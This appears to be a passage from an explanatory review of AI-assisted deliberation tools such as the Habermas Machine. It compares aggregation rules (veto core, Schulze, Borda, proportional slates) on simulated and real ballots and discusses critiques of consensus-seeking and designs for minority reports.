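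Chooi and colleagues prefer the veto core partly because it protects every group, not only those defined in advance. Suppose two of the six supporters are night-shift nurses who can't accept M without an exemption. No bridging formula gives them a veto, because they are only a third of their cluster and the rest still approve. Under the veto core, they could strike out a draft even though nobody had defined them as a group, but because they are two people in ten, the slate would need at least six drafts.

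Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, is the clearest case of bridging applied to AI-drafted text. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes a design in which people and language models submit notes to the same pool. Human raters judge all the notes, and the platform shows only those that raters with different perspectives find helpful. Raters could also explain their objections, which a model could use to revise a note immediately.

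Notes are only loosely comparable to statements in political deliberation. A note usually has to correct or add something definite, so raters would have little use for a sentence like V. They also judge whether the note is helpful, not whether they want its contents to become policy. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilding project is closer in subject, but the model there polished what had already passed the bridging filter.

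### Tests with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared the rules on six topics, including abortion, healthcare and policing. For each trial, they drew 100 personas, short descriptions of invented Americans, and had GPT-5 mini write one statement for each. The same model then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. They took random samples of 20 voters and 20 statements, used each rule to choose a winner from the sample, and calculated that winner's critical ε against the full set of voters and statements.

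The veto rule was veto by consumption, in which all voters wear down their least favourite remaining statement at the same rate until one is left. The figures below are mean critical ε on the three most polarising topics, and lower is better.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
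| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

The veto rule had an advantage because it is designed to find the same core that the measure is based on. Its result shows that a sample of 20 can stand in for 100, but not that people would prefer its winners. More surprisingly, plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics, perhaps because similar statements split the vote.

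The Schulze method did well on average. On abortion, its winner had a critical ε below 0.01 in 75% of trials, compared with 95% for the veto rule. In the worst 1% of trials, the winner's critical ε was about 0.14 or more, compared with 0.07 for M in the congestion-charge case. This pattern fits Chooi and colleagues' objection to relying on averages.

The voters in these trials were simulated, and the researchers did not measure how specific the winning statements were. A detailed compromise or a sentence like V could have a critical ε of zero. The pool also lacked statements like D, because the prompt asked every persona to look for common ground in a "bridging statement". The experiment therefore compares rules on a pool of attempted compromises and doesn't show what happens to an uncompromising minority draft.

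Chooi and colleagues also applied the rules to real ballots, including rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. The order was similar, with the Borda count consistently having the lowest critical ε among the standard rules and plurality the highest.

### When a model writes the compromise

A model can also write a new compromise instead of choosing from the slate. Chooi and colleagues tried this with different amounts of information about the 20 sampled voters. They then repeated the test with populations made up only of conservative or only of progressive personas. On abortion, the mean critical ε was:

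| What the model received | All personas | Conservatives only | Progressives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic alone | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| The 20 sampled statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Veto rule, for comparison | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |

The compromises came close to the veto core with a mixed population but were much worse with conservative voters, where the model did worse without any information about the voters than a random choice from the statements (0.1751). Descriptions of the voters helped more than their rankings, but still left a critical ε of 0.1065.

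Part of this may come from the prompts, which called for a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives. A group of conservatives may not want the national middle ground on abortion. But the model received the same instruction for the progressive group, where the results hardly changed, so the middle ground it produced seems to have been closer to the progressive personas' views.

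When the model knew the personas, the decline was mostly confined to abortion. On the other five topics, results changed little between mixed and conservative voters, and on two of them the results were better with conservative voters. A model that writes the compromise may therefore serve most groups well but fail a group on a question where its views are far from the model's default. The veto rule did not have this problem because it used only the voters' rankings of statements written from their own perspectives.

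### Strong positions and concrete plans

*Habermolt* compared methods and measured how directly a policymaker could act on the winning text. In one method, which was close to seeding, a model wrote 15 candidates for each discussion, with instructions to find a position that a substantial minority or slim majority held passionately. The agents ranked the candidates, and a Bradley-Terry model determined the winner from the rankings.

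The winning statements did badly on both representativeness and actionability. The two language-model judges rated them more representative than an ordinary single-prompt statement in only 14% and 23% of clear comparisons. The judges scored their actionability at 1.9 and 1.3 out of 5, close to the ordinary statement's 1.8 and 1.4.

The drafts were probably not concrete even before they were ranked. One statement written with the same instructions, but never put to a vote, scored only 1.7 and 1.1 for actionability. The developers also had each agent write from its own user's opinion, then chose the most disagreeable statement from that pool. It scored 1.9 and 1.2. "No charge, ever" may please a passionate minority, but it doesn't tell a city official what to do about traffic. A model needs a separate instruction to name an actor, an action and a date.

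Changing the aggregation rule on the deployed platform made little difference. Replacing the Schulze method with the Bradley-Terry method on the same rankings raised each judge's actionability score by only 0.1. The platform prompts agents to find common ground across all perspectives, so its slates may have contained few drafts like M or D that the two rules could rank differently.

### What a single winner discards

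When a rule picks one winner, it can also discard drafts that most people would have accepted. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured how often this happens with chatbot answers. They recruited 20 Malaysian participants and collected three answers to each of 107 questions about local life. Three participants judged each question's answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 questions (79%), at least two answers had majority support, so a single-winner rule would have discarded at least one of them.

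The rule also changed which answers looked popular. A majority accepted the answers in the third position on 73 questions, but those answers won on only 14. Single-winner selection discarded 80% of their acceptances. Answers in the first position won on 57 questions, although those in the second position had slightly more acceptances overall. With only three judges, ties must have been common, and how the researchers broke them may explain part of the first position's lead.

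Chua and colleagues interpret the discarded answers as reflecting different cultural and practical perspectives. Some of the written justifications support this, but the 79% figure alone does not. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each judgment were an independent draw with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of questions would still have two or more answers with majority support. The figure shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that each answer has its own group of supporters.

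In the congestion-charge case, a majority accepts both M and V, so a single-winner rule that elects one discards the other. D has only four supporters and would not appear in such a count.

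## When people disagree, should the process return one statement or several?

The content a single-winner vote discards matters less if the group needs a single text. Some groups do, but others only have to report their members' views to someone else.

### The case for one statement

Tessler and colleagues begin their 2024 paper from the premise that people must agree before they can act collectively. In their 2026 assessment, they give the example of US rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old rules considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored medical urgency. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public feedback, a new algorithm that weighs ten variables replaced the old rules.

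Two contradictory algorithms can't allocate the same kidney, so returning a slate of statements would have left the work unfinished. The example also shows that one statement can combine several groups' concerns if those concerns can be weighed against each other. That is harder with the congestion charge, because it either starts before the new bus lines run or doesn't.

A single statement can express more than one view. The 2024 paper argues that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process, a "settled disagreement", without agreeing with everything in it. Suppose a draft reads, "Six of us want to charge every car now, and four want the new bus lines first." All ten participants could accept it as accurate.

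But R would probably lose in the Habermas Machine. Participants rank the drafts by how much they agree with them, so the six supporters of the charge would presumably put M (charge every car) above R, and M would win by six votes to four. Endorsement ratings have a related problem, because the experiments asked whether participants personally agreed with a statement. People who agree with M want the charge, but people who agree with R may only think the description is correct. Researchers would need to ask about support and accuracy separately to find out how often people endorse a settled disagreement.

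### The case for several

A proportional slate keeps D (buses first) in wording that suits its supporters, and D's share of the slate shows how many supporters it has. *Habermolt* draws a similar contrast between the Habermas Machine, which condenses opinions into one text, and Polis, which maps how they divide.

This information can matter after the decision. Suppose the group settles on C, the compromise that would charge every car from the day the new bus lines open, and the bus lines are then delayed by five years. From C alone, the council can't tell whether the group would rather charge now or keep waiting. From a slate with three copies of M and two of D, the council could tell that six people wanted the charge immediately. But it couldn't tell that everyone would have accepted C, because the slate only matches people to the statements they like most.

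The case for several statements is stronger in large groups. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table would find common ground, and the system would then combine the results ten at a time until one remained.

Having each table pass on one statement could remove a minority's view at the first step. If 200 of the 1,000 residents want buses first and the seating is random, they will have a majority at fewer than one table in 100 on average. If each table's statement follows its majority, their demand will almost disappear before the tables are combined. If the whole group chose a slate of five statements instead, 200 people who agree on D would be enough to claim one of them. Organisers could keep the tables and avoid much of this loss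 by having each one pass on two statements.

A slate leaves the choice of statement to whoever receives it. A council that already favours the charge can quote M, one that opposes it can quote D, and both can claim public support. A single statement makes this harder, but it can hide what people gave up to reach it. Nobody reading C would know that the six had wanted to start at once.

### Does aiming for consensus misread deliberation?

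The Habermas Machine's name has made this a dispute about philosophy as well as design. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the designers misread Habermas by presenting agreement as the natural result of rational deliberation. In Habermas's theory, people who deliberate must be open to reaching agreement, since someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically. But their discussion can succeed even if they still disagree at the end. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article, and he holds that any result must remain open to challenge because it may be wrong.

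According to Palomo Hernández, the Habermas Machine cannot end by finding that the participants' positions are irreconcilable. This is true of the procedure, because the Schulze method selects a draft even if everyone dislikes all of them. Organisers could fix this by setting a minimum level of endorsement and, if no draft reaches it, reporting that the group found no common statement. The criticism is less convincing when applied to the text, since a winning draft could describe a disagreement, as R does.

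Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other, so an exchange of arguments cannot explain any change of mind. Participants see other people's reasons in the drafts, but they can't question the people who gave them. The objection applies equally to the proportional slates in the abortion pilot, whose participants also wrote and rated alone. It is a reason to let people talk to each other, whether the process returns one statement or several.

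Another criticism, Palomo Hernández's claim that the machine's approach to fairness is utilitarian, fits the 2022 version cited there better than the 2024 version. The 2022 version chose the draft with the highest predicted average agreement. The 2024 version combines rankings instead, so its weakness is that a narrow majority can win, however strongly the others object.

Other critics share the concern about consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (2025), Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but sees problems with a consensus generator, including the kind of agreement it produces and how far it includes different moral views. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a CACM commentary, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that deliberation has to explore conflicting ideas and values. Sætra worries that the machine may become a "consensus machine" that finds compromise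 wording without addressing the underlying tensions. Sætra also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

Habermas also objected, in an April 2025 article in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that is summarised in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). He argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and said that they were apparently using his name for promotion. Google DeepMind replied that it had no intention of using the name for any future project or service. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) reports that he had not approved the use of his name. His objection carries weight on what his theory means, but a system based on a misreading of it can still help a group.

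Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the criticism. In their 2024 paper, they acknowledge that people may question whether agreement is a desirable goal, and reply that several views may persist after deliberation. They develop this reply in their 2026 paper, where they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. Common ground can then be a statement like "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. It can also mean that people accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with the content. They describe the machine's texts as proposals that participants can criticise, approve or reject, not as binding policy.

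The paper was presented at a workshop in April 2025, before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so it answers the general criticism rather than that article. It is a good answer about what such a system could do. But it describes the 2024 statements as taking the form "We believe ABC", so the experiments offer little evidence about statements that list disagreements. At the end of each discussion, participants chose between two winning statements and could not reject both.

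Tessler and colleagues concede that people who never meet may miss out on trust and empathy. They also cite surveys in which participants said that they felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers are some evidence against the machine forcing agreement, but a dissenter can feel no pressure and still find their main demand missing from the text.

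### When is equal space false balance?

Critics of news reporting use "false balance" for coverage that makes a marginal position look as well supported as a mainstream one. A slate of statements can do this if it gives one person's view as much space as a view shared by nine. One solution is to make each statement's length proportional to its support, but printing the number of supporters beside each statement is simpler and leaves the smallest group enough room to give a reason.

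If readers can see how many people support each statement, giving the statements equal space is reasonable when readers need to weigh arguments, because an argument can be good even if few people make it. It is also reasonable when a small group would bear most of the consequences. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) describes a hypothetical discussion of urban transport among 200 people, 12 of whom argue for disability access. Those 12 would need a slate of at least 17 statements to be sure of getting one, yet they may know things about boarding a bus that the other 188 don't. The case for equal space is weaker when a small group has an ordinary preference and no special stake or information.

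Counting supporters doesn't catch factual errors. Tessler and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their system doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. Proportional slates have the same weakness, because any large enough group can get a statement onto the slate, even if the group's beliefs are false. Organisers therefore need to check factual claims separately and correct popular errors as readily as rare ones.

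A single statement can also misrepresent how many people hold each view. "Residents are divided" fairly describes a group split five to five but is misleading for a group split nine to one. Critique rounds may make this worse, because people who are happy with a draft have little to write about and objectors supply most of the new material. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the minority's estimated weight after the critiques was 0.36, above its 29% share of the group.

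If every person should have equal influence on the wording, 0.36 is too much. But a minority has to live with a policy that mostly follows the majority's wishes, so it may be fair to grant it a condition that barely burdens the majority, such as an exemption for nurses on night shifts. Delaying the whole charge for years would burden the majority too much, and the four opponents shouldn't get that merely because they wrote longer critiques. The final choice between the original and the revision gives the majority some protection against this.

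Zaghouani proposes letting members of underrepresented groups challenge more clauses. Each member could challenge 3 + 2(1 − p) clauses per round, where p is their group's share of the participants, while everyone else could challenge three. For the 12 people who want disability access, p is 0.06, so each would get about five challenges. Together they would have about 60, while the other 188 people would have 564. The extra challenges make it easier for the small group to be heard without letting it dominate the round.

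### A proportional slate as the ballot

Organisers could combine the two products by generating a proportional slate and then holding a vote on it. This would provide the more varied candidates that Tessler and colleagues want. If D's supporters meet the quota, everyone will read D before voting, but D will still lose under majority rule.

The compromise may not reach the ballot. Suppose everyone rates C 5 out of 6. On a slate of five, C would have to take a place from M or D, and two people on that side could object under balanced justified representation, as they could to V. The guarantee therefore excludes C from the slate, although C might be the best text both camps could accept, and a veto or bridging rule might have chosen it. To avoid this, organisers would have to add shared drafts before the vote.

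Neither of Fish and colleagues' pilots tested this combination, because both ended once people had rated the slate. The Habermas Machine has people vote on several drafts, but it doesn't select them proportionally.

### A shared statement with a minority report

Judges in many courts publish dissenting opinions alongside the majority's ruling. A deliberation system could do the same by drafting a report from the opinions of the people who ranked the winning statement last. In the congestion-charge case, the group would adopt M and attach D, with a note that four of the ten participants support D. D would survive in full because it would not have to win a vote.

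The report could still have little effect if officials read only the main statement, and a minimum group size could leave the smallest groups without a report. The promise of a report may also weaken the minority's bargaining position. If the six know that D will be published anyway, they have less reason to accept the bus condition in the text that the council will act on. The four would then lose a partial concession in the main statement and get a complete account of their view in an appendix. Holding the critique round first and limiting the report to what remains in dispute would reduce this risk.

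There seems to be no published trial of minority reports drafted by a language model.

### Agreed clauses with listed disagreements

A single document can also separate what the group agrees on from what it doesn't. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review has used documents like this, written by people. A panel of voters studies a ballot measure, then gives other voters its shared findings and arguments for and against. For the congestion charge, the document might say that everyone wants cleaner air and better buses, six people want the charge now, and four want the bus lines first.

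Zaghouani describes an untested AI version. Each draft must represent the main opinion clusters, include at least one minority critique, and have a "tension" line that names unresolved conflicts. The system would choose the draft with the highest score:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft reflects all the clusters, diversity how well it reflects the minority ones, and erasure how far it omits important critiques. The Greek letters are weights, and they can decide the outcome. Suppose one draft promises "inclusive design" and another requires wheelchair-accessible vehicles, with these invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

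| | "Inclusive design" | Wheelchair-accessible vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Diversity | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Erasure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score with all weights at 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Score with endorsement at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The specific draft wins when the weights are equal, but the vaguer one wins when endorsement counts for most of the score. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives should agree on acceptable ranges for the weights before deliberation begins.

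In Zaghouani's example, the system flags a draft that reflects the disability-access group poorly, with a similarity of 0.52, below the suggested minimum of 0.7. A member of the group objects that "inclusive design" leaves out the group's central demand, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The model generates three new wordings, the member chooses one, and the system scores the statement again.

The demand could still disappear at several points. The similarity measure might highly score a sentence that mentions wheelchair-accessible vehicles only to reject them. A draft needs to include only one minority critique, so it could include a different group's critique instead. The whole group also has to approve the final text. If the 12 people object to the result, they can't force a reconsideration on their own, because the suggested threshold is 20% of active participants, or 40 people if all 200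 are active.

The list of disagreements can be vague too. "Some residents have concerns about timing" is true of D's supporters, but the council wouldn't learn from it that they want no charge before the buses run. Organisers could prevent this by letting each side approve the line that states its own position. The four would then decide whether the line describes their demand correctly, and the six would have no vote on it.
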